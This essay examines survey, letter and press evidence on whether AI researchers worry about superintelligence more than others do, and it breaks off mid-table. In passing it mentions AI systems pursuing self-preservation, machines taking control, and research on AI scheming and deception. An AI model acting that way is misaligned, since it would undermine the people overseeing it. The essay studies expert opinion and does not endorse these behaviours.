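# Do AI researchers take superintelligence more seriously than other experts do? Surveys, open letters and press coverage

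## What it means to be over-represented among the concerned

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI. In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced and only has to match humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told survey respondents that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is close to superintelligence.

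In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe that leaves survivors can still qualify. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. People often state one without giving a time span or saying whether it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, and the figures vary widely. Field cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

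When experts disagree this much, arguments about superintelligence often turn into arguments about who is worried. On one account, the people closest to the technology are the ones leading the warnings. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" in a post reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (Zeteo, 2026). Two months later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models.

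On the opposite account, the alarm comes from outsiders and from a few insiders with large audiences. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, of whom only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. It describes a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices". Tech Brew (2025) quoted an earlier passage in which the survey team complained that some of the loudest voices lead AI companies and others are "self-proclaimed 'experts'". Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that although computer scientists were among the first to raise the alarm, most of their colleagues worry about other things.

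These accounts may be compatible even though they sound contradictory, because "worried" covers several states of mind and "leading" can refer to a rate, a head count or a share of media coverage.

### Four ways of taking it seriously

A person can take superintelligence seriously by paying attention to it, assigning a substantial probability to catastrophe, naming it as their greatest worry, or supporting action against it. Surveys usually measure one or two of these, and headline writers tend to treat all four as the same.

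Imagine a computer vision researcher who has skimmed two articles about superintelligence and could not explain the main arguments. When a pollster asks her for the chance of an AI catastrophe, she says 5%, the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. When the pollster asks for her main worry, she writes "misinformation", because she sees it every week. Then a colleague forwards her a letter asking governments to prepare ways of slowing AI down, and she signs it.

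Her views are consistent. A 5% chance is one in twenty, so if she thinks the catastrophe would be more than twenty times as bad as the misinformation she expects for certain, she has good reason to sign, even if misinformation remains her main everyday worry. But whether she is classed as concerned depends on what the analyst counts. She is unconcerned by her main worry and concerned by her signature. If the analyst uses her probability estimate instead, she is concerned at a threshold of 5% but not at 10%.

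Real respondents show the same divisions. Field surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. In addition, 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. Familiarity with the literature on AI risk was less common than concern. One of its basic ideas is "instrumental convergence", the thesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard the name.

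A group that worries more about AI can even be less supportive of restraint. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment (keeping AI systems in line with human aims) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. The same group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are differences between groups, so the worried 5% may not be the ones who want speed, but belief in AGI would still be a misleading stand-in for caution.

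Some researchers do measure perceived risk, confidence and priority separately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did so when it polled the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. It then needed separate benchmarks, using a survey of AI researchers for the probabilities and polls of students and the general public for the priorities.

### The representation ratio

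For a given definition of "concerned", a group is over-represented if its share of the concerned is larger than its share of the population. The representation ratio is the first share divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 means that the group is as common among the concerned as in the population.

In a hypothetical population of one million scientists, 10,000 are AI researchers and 990,000 work on something else. If 40% of the AI researchers and 10% of the others are concerned about superintelligence, that is 4,000 AI researchers and 99,000 others, or 103,000 people in total. AI researchers are then 3.9% of the concerned scientists and 1% of all the scientists, so their representation ratio is 3.9.

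So AI researchers are far more likely than their colleagues to take the matter seriously, but they are such a small group that 96% of the scientists who take it seriously are not AI researchers. The statements "AI researchers lead the alarm" and "most of the alarmed know little about AI" could therefore both be correct descriptions of this population.

Press coverage can add to this over-representation. If 60 of every 100 concerned scientists quoted in the press were AI researchers, who make up only 3.9% of concerned scientists, coverage would inflate their share by a further factor of about 15. A concerned AI researcher would be about 37 times as likely to be quoted as a concerned scientist from another field. Newspaper readers would conclude that concern about superintelligence is found mainly among AI researchers. They would be right that AI researchers are more likely to be concerned,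 but about 96% of concerned scientists work in other fields.

There is a second way to compute the ratio, which is often handier because it uses what surveys report:

ratio = (rate of concern within the group) ÷ (rate of concern in the whole population)

In the example that is 40% divided by 10.3%, or 3.9 again. This form also shows that the ratio has a maximum, because no group can be more than 100% concerned. If 10.3% of the population is concerned, the maximum is 9.7. For popular views it is very low. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. If every AI researcher in the country agreed, their ratio against the public would be only 1.8 using the lowest figure and 1.3 using the highest. A ratio near 1 on such a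 question could still mean that nearly all researchers agree.

A list of signatures alone does not give either form of the ratio. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement calling for tools to slow automated AI development, lists 1,171 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. Turning that count into a rate requires knowing how many employees could have signed and roughly how many of them saw the statement.

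### Who counts as an AI researcher, and compared with whom

SiliconANGLE called the employees who signed that statement "AI researchers" in the headline and "tech workers" in the first sentence of *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). One possible way to define AI researchers is by employment at a frontier company, but this includes lawyers and recruiters and excludes professors who don't also work at a company. A common alternative is authorship at a major conference. Field contacted mostly people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. O'Donovan and colleagues used the broadest definition, counting anyone listed as an author on a paper in four AI-related categories of the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 165,226 such people, including scientists from other fields who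 apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI.

The definition of "AI researcher" matters a good deal. In the invented population of a million scientists, suppose the same 103,000 remain concerned and only the definition changes, widening from a small core to include the circles around it.

| Who counts as an AI researcher (invented figures) | Number | Concerned | Share of all the concerned | Ratio |
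|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of frontier companies | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 0.7% | 6.8 |
| Conference authors | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 3.9% | 3.9 |
| Anyone who has posted an AI paper | 100,000 | 15,000 (15%) | 14.6% | 1.5 |

Both rival accounts look stronger under the narrow label than under the wide one. Under the narrow label, the over-representation ratio is nearly 7, and more than 99% of the concerned are outside the group.

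Concern need not decline so neatly with distance from the centre. Field asked respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The industry group, which readers might take to be the insiders, was the most sceptical of the three, although it included any engineer or researcher in the field, not only staff of frontier companies. There were at most about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through the same fellowship that funded the survey. Still, the averages suggest that a sample's result could depend heavily on how many safety researchers it includes.

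The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. If 40% of the invented AI researchers are concerned, compared with, say, 20% of all professionals, the ratio is 2. If 50% of the public is concerned, the ratio of researchers to the public is 0.8, so the same researchers are under-represented. Something similar happens with real figures. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 9% of AI researchers said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28% of the British public in an official survey from the year before, a ratio of about 0.3. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries (though the team found no substantial differences when it checked those based in Britain) and the question covers every kind of risk, not just superintelligence. Still, it suggests that even if AI researchers are more worried than other scientists, they may not be more worried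 than the public.

### Where selection enters

Even if AI researchers are over-represented among people concerned about superintelligence, that does not show that knowing about AI causes concern, though people tend to read it that way. Concerned people may be more likely to become AI researchers in the first place. Someone who worries about superintelligence at twenty, for example, may well go into AI safety. Selection can also work the other way, since people who expect AI to do great good have a reason to build it and people who expect disaster have a reason to stay out. These two effects could cancel, or either could be larger, and a survey of people already in the field cannot separate them from the effect of expertise.

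Field found that respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23), and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be so, but people who already worry about AI also read about it, which would produce the same correlation. The correlation also accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning respondents one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the data could not establish that the readings had any effect. One excerpt is a weak test of what years of study might do, and just 87 people continued the survey after reading theirs, but the result lends no support to the idea that exposure to the arguments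 is enough to raise concern.

Selection also occurs when people decide whether to answer a survey. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and got a response rate of 7.6%; Field wrote to 1,090 people and estimates a rate of 10%. Both acknowledge that the people who replied may differ from those who did not. A low response rate biases the result only if concerned and unconcerned people reply at different rates, but the error can then be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 invented AI researchers, 40% are concerned. If 12% of the concerned reply but only 6% of the rest do, the survey team receives 480 replies from concerned researchers and 360 from the others, and reports that 57% of AI researchers are concerned. Inviting more people would not help, because the two groups would still reply at different rates. Nor can an outsider assume which group replies more often. An invitation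 that mentions catastrophe might attract people who are worried about it, or people who are tired of hearing about it.

Journalists make the last selection. A reporter covering AI risk looks for a concerned person with the right credentials, and the people who fit are rarely typical of either their profession or the concerned. Often they have done something newsworthy, such as resigning. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, led with one resignation, Coxon's, although the headline refers to researchers in the plural. Zeteo gathered nine experts who had issued warnings, but a reporter could find nine such people whether nearly everyone in their profession agreed with them or hardly anyone did.

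## 2014 and 2015: the claim that only outsiders were worried

The claim that everyone worries about superintelligence except the people who work on AI took shape within about a year. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that AI far beyond human ability could pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that humanity might not survive. Late that year the physicist Stephen Hawking said that fully developed AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, predicted that AI would soon be "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reddit users, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", and TechRadar's *Scared of robots* reprinted his answer.

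Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted the worries of a philosopher, a physicist and two entrepreneurs with the views of "genuine A.I. researchers", who were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". Ramez Naam, writing on the blog Marginal Revolution, made the same point about Musk, Hawking and Gates: "None of them are AI researchers". Some researchers agreed in public. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the enslavement or destruction of humans by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" (quoted in Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*).

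The strong form of the claim was that AI researchers are not worried. By March the same magazine, Popular Science, had published a weaker, more careful form in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*: of those who work in AI, "few are particularly worried about runaway superintelligence". One worried researcher is enough to refute the strong claim, but testing the weak one requires counting what share of researchers are worried.

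Nobody at the magazine had counted how many AI researchers were worried. The January article's writer explained that he had chosen his interviewees for their work in machine learning and not for their opinions, which was reasonable. But he quoted only four people, and two of them had founded the same start-up, Vicarious. The others were Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI. Bengio told the magazine that people in his field were worried about "fear-mongering", which might drive away investors and students. Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* quotes a statement Bengio made eight years later, in which he said that his opinion had changed.

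Outsiders and insiders were also less divided than the articles suggested. In May 2014 Hawking had co-written a newspaper article which said that "Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last. His co-authors were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook.

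### The January 2015 open letter

On 2 January 2015, about 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a three-day conference on AI safety hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute invited no reporters and would not release a full list of attendees. The following week it published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with a longer research document attached.

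The mildly worded letter asks researchers to work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" and mentions "potential pitfalls" in passing. The attached document covers many topics, including a section on superintelligence. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), news outlets nonetheless presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in research. The magazine singled out the headlines at CNET and BBC News. Neither story quoted anyone who helped write the letter, and the magazine's writer complained that hurried reporters used old remarks by Musk and Hawking as context.

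If that account is right, some of the evidence for the claim that only outsiders were worried came from the press coverage. AI researchers had written a document about their own field, but readers saw it alongside comments from a physicist and an entrepreneur. Someone who followed the subject only through such stories would have had good reason to think that AI researchers had nothing to do with the concern.

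The magazine's own correction went too far the other way. The writer said that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but gave no figure. He relied mainly on Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter. Selman said of an AI takeover that "it's not that big of a worry for us", and thought that "a few people" should study it. Soon after the article appeared, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and the writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

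A signature on this letter is therefore poor evidence that the signer was worried about superintelligence. Selman could support it while thinking superintelligence a minor topic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed it. He expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and its risks to become practically important after that. Later letters used blunter wording, so their signatures are easier to interpret.

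### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Some numbers did exist. Between late 2012 and mid-2013, before the book and the celebrity warnings, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a short questionnaire to four groups:

- **PT-AI:** people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
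- **AGI:** people who attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database.

The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume it would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column below is a stress test rather than a survey finding, and shows what each average would have been if everyone who didn't reply had answered 0%.

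| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe | Mean if all non-respondents had said 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% | 9% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% | 16% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% | 2% |

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a later summary, condenses this to around 20% for people in the philosophy of AI "or other very speculative fields" and around 7% for people in normal technical research. Weighting by replies gives similar figures, 22% for the first two groups combined and 7% for the other two.

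That ordering favours the sceptics. On average, mainstream researchers gave existential catastrophe about a third of the probability that the theorists and AGI enthusiasts gave it. If closeness to ordinary technical work made people more alarmed, the mainstream researchers' average should have been the higher one. But their average of 7%, about one chance in fourteen, counts against the strong claim that AI researchers were not worried.

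Müller and Bostrom report only averages for this question, so we can't tell how many of the top-cited researchers held such a view. The mean of 8% among the 29 respondents could have come from two people answering 100% and 27 answering about 1%, so the typical top-cited researcher may have been close to dismissive.

The two more worried groups, PT-AI and AGI, included many computer scientists, so the split was not between philosophers and engineers. Of the survey's 170 replies, 107 came from computer scientists and only 20 from philosophers. The EETN and TOP100 groups gave 55 replies, so even if all of those came from computer scientists, at least 52 of the 115 replies from the PT-AI and AGI groups must have as well. Müller and Bostrom call these two groups "theoretical" at one point, but elsewhere they say that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work. The AGI group stood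 apart because it was committed to building general intelligence when most of the field worked on narrower problems.

The AGI group also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 28% against 20% in the TOP100 group. Its median respondent thought it 90% likely that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, while the TOP100 median was 50%. Some of the gap in p(doom) may therefore reflect disagreement about whether superintelligence would arrive at all, rather than about how dangerous it would be.

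Selection bias could have distorted these results. People in the PT-AI and AGI groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise, and they replied far more often than the others. The invitation to the TOP100 group said that Bostrom would use the answers in a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*, which may have put off people who thought the subject silly. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time".

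To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, pressed them by personal email and got three more replies. On average, those three did not expect AI later than the others did, but three replies are too few to settle the question, and the comparison covered only when AI would arrive, not what it would do. The stress test is more informative about how the groups rank. If non-respondents were dismissive, the true averages were lower than the reported ones in every group and the drop was largest in the mainstream groups, so the relative gap was wider than the reported one. The gap would close only if mainstream researchers who did not reply were considerably more worried than those who did.

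The survey's pooled figure of 18% for all respondents depends heavily on the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. All four groups worked in AI or on its theory, and Müller and Bostrom surveyed no separate group of physicists or entrepreneurs. They therefore could not show whether outsiders were more worried than insiders, only that concern varied considerably among people who could arguably be called insiders.

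### Alexander's list

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander responded to the articles claiming that only outsiders were worried. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (Alexander, 2015), he complained that the articles kept quoting only the same few sceptics, such as LeCun and Andrew Ng of the search company Baidu. He listed ten living researchers as counterexamples, plus the computing pioneers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. To qualify, a person had to work in AI, be a highly cited professor at a good university or a respected scientist in industry, and have made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity" (runaway technological change driven by AI), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both.

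The list starts with Russell, who had written that machines more capable than humans could lead to "species-ending problems". Richard Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward), had said that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, had described machines that design better versions of themselves as an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

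This refutes the strong claim. Several leading AI researchers were worried, some well before Hawking and Musk spoke up, and Turing had written that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Concern in the field also extended beyond a few famous names. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered its question about an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

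The list cannot refute the weak claim, that few AI researchers were worried. If 200 people had the standing to qualify, ten names would be 5% of them; if 2,000 did, 0.5%. Alexander was looking for concerned researchers, so his list doesn't show how many unconcerned ones he passed over. There may also have been more concerned researchers than he listed, because his rules excluded anyone who had not expressed concern publicly. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never done so were telling him privately that the field had to take the issue very seriously. Grace (2017) later made the general objection in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*: a collection of quotes can show that many big names are concerned, but not how many names there are in total. The same objection applies to the four interviewees in Popular Science.

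The entry rules also combined two of the attitudes that the previous section separated. People qualified if they expected superintelligence, whether or not they feared it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, took superintelligence seriously but was not warning against it. He looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's "evolutionary heirs".

Two days after the first comments on the list appeared, Krakovna (2015) recommended it in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, as a "comprehensive review" of the opinions of prominent AI researchers. This description overstated the list's scope, because a review of opinions would have had to include researchers who were not worried.

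Alexander argued that the field had not split into believers and sceptics, because both sides wanted a few capable people to start on the problem while nobody panicked or banned research. LeCun, the most vocal sceptic, had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk called for thought and "precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists often quoted as a voice of calm, thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Gates was on the worried side, but in an interview excerpted in *Bill Gates* he called the problem "very worthy of study and time" and rejected stopping or slowing AI.

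The agreement was real, but it covered only what to do in 2015. LeCun and Russell could both approve of a small research programme while disagreeing widely about how likely disaster was. Alexander conceded that serious differences remained over how urgently to act. These differences were mostly about whether AI might improve so abruptly that nobody would have time to prepare once the danger was visible. He doubted that most researchers with opinions on the matter had understood that possibility.

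Harald K, one of the first commenters under the post, raised the problem of self-selection into the field and compared worried AI researchers to the surprising number of astrophysicists who believe in microbes on Mars. Alexander replied that a critic could distrust AI researchers as biased or everyone else as ignorant, but that doing both meant "you've successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone". This is a fair complaint about people who switch objections to suit the occasion, but it does not answer Harald K, because insiders can be self-selected and outsiders uninformed at the same time. In that case, the number of worried people in either group is weak evidence of the risk, which has to be judged on the arguments.

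Surveys soon replaced lists. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled his colleagues and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom. MIT Technology Review then published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Counting papers

Another kind of evidence is what researchers work on, which does not depend on who answers a questionnaire. Bostrom used a simple measure of this in his 2013 paper on existential risk. A bar chart shows how many academic papers Scopus, a large database of research literature, listed in August 2012 for the search phrases "dung beetle", "snowboarding", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Bostrom found it striking how little attention extinction had received compared with less important topics.

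The comparison is memorable but weak, because a paper on dung beetles will probably use the words "dung beetle", but a paper on nuclear winter, engineered pandemics or the control of AI may never use the phrase "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that a lot of literature is relevant to particular existential risks. He also pointed out that the biggest risks are hard to study with standard research methods, so a scientist could be very worried and still have nothing to publish.

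The chart gives totals for papers in the database without specifying a year, but a 2013 news article, the Oxford Martin School's *How are humans going to become extinct?*, also changed these to papers published "last year". Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected to the tone, saying that Bostrom was belittling legitimate research, but did not dispute the numbers. The chart has a more basic defect as evidence in the dispute over AI researchers, because it covers extinction from any cause and research from any field.

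Two newer papers count AI research directly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics or another category, based on its title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers ten venues and finds that safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and by 2025 safety papers slightly outnumbered them.

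The shares of papers accepted at elite venues probably overstate safety's share of AI research as a whole. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, searched a far larger body of literature and estimated that about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 dealt with AI safety. That was about 2% of all AI research, even under a very broad definition of safety. Most of the recent growth came after 2023, so the current share may be higher.

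An AI safety paper isn't necessarily about superintelligence or written by someone who is worried. In the three-conference count, the largest category is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Both kinds of research are useful to anyone who wants a reliable product. Only 34 papers fall under scheming and deception, and 164 under scalable oversight, which includes methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Those two categories, arguably the closest to the scenario in Bostrom's book, make up 0.35% of all papers accepted over the eight years.

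Paper counts therefore measure attention, which depends on money, fashion and commercial need as well as fear. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The survey population differs from conference authors, but if that figure is roughly right for them too, many of those who now write safety papers have some other main worry.

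The source of the growth fits that reading. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to an organisation or funder that specialises in AI safety or supports it. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers checked were. Safety research has spread well beyond the small community that took it up first, either because more AI researchers now share that community's fears or because making AI systems behave as intended has become an ordinary part of building them.

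## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Most of the numbers people cite about AI researchers and extinction come from two large surveys. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In a University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. People usually cite the first figure to argue that researchers are alarmed and the second to argue that they are not. The surveys ran only eight months apart, in October 2023 and in June and July 2024, so a change in researchers' views is unlikely to explain the difference.

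### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The research group AI Impacts ran this survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. The 2023 edition seems to be the latest. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published its full results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025.

The survey team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and reached 18,459 working email addresses. They first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's views about extinction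 would not affect whether they replied. But it linked to earlier editions of the survey, so recipients could have found out what kinds of questions to expect.

Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

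| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |

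Respondents gave a slightly higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI (last row) than to extinction from AI in general (second row). The first should be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and chance could account for the four-point gap, but the expected drop is still missing. Perhaps naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine. In any case, these probabilities are too uncertain to treat as precise to within a factor of two.

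The survey questions cover more than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. However, the direct questions include futures in which people survive but are powerless, and the main question mentions extinction only as an example.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 58% of all respondents.

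The survey also asked more directly about superintelligence. The median respondent thought it 10% likely that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% likely within 30 years. The typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI, but gradually. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the automation of every occupation rather than every task, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many answers depended on the phrasing.

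The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, even though ChatGPT was released and two open letters about AI risk attracted wide publicity between the two surveys. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

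### Objections to the Expert Survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

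Dietterich is right that the main question contains the assumption, but the three direct questions don't, and the answers to them were no lower. Some respondents may have carried the assumption over from one question to the next, but if it caused most of the concern, answers to the direct questions should have been at least somewhat lower.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would come about, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from harms that are already happening. One question did name a cause, loss of control, but it didn't explain how that would lead to people dying. Respondents also didn't have to justify their numbers. Dietterich doubted that most of them did a careful risk analysis, and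 he is probably right, since the median time to complete the whole questionnaire was 16 minutes.

This is a serious objection to using the 5% as an estimate of the risk. It matters less if the aim is to find out what researchers think, because a loosely reasoned 5% still comes from someone who doesn't dismiss the possibility. But asking for a percentage may have inflated the answers, because people who think something is very unlikely tend to write 1 or 5, and few write 0.001. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen examples of unlikely events.

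Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the group's research, replied in Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She added that she had written a long case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. Her reply is a good answer to the suggestion that nobody should ask about existential risk, but it doesn't remove the worry about framing.

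Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and said that busy senior people like her ignore such invitations, which leaves "more junior people". Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. In line with Mitchell's second point, authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as authors in general. People in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. But 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, about the same as in the full sample. The figure was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

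Such checks can compare only public information, such as citations and employers, so they can't show whether researchers who worry about AI were more willing to reply than equally well-cited colleagues who don't. Grace and colleagues point out that only 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so this group can't have dominated the results, though it might still have been over-represented. If only 3% of the people who ignored the invitation had thought that much about it, the group would have been more than three times as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

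The 38% who gave at least 10% on the main question were about one in eighteen of those the team contacted. Even if everyone who did not answer it would have said 0%, that is still more than 1,000 published AI researchers, so this level of concern extends well beyond a few prominent insiders.

### The London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the Expert Survey's whole approach. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. They preferred to ask an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

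The researchers received 3,718 answers. Topic-modelling software proved unhelpful, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher went through a tenth of them and produced 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could fall into up to three categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

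The survey splits superintelligence across several categories, so readers have to look at more than one to find how many people were worried about it.

| Code | Share of answers | An answer with this code |
|---|---|---|
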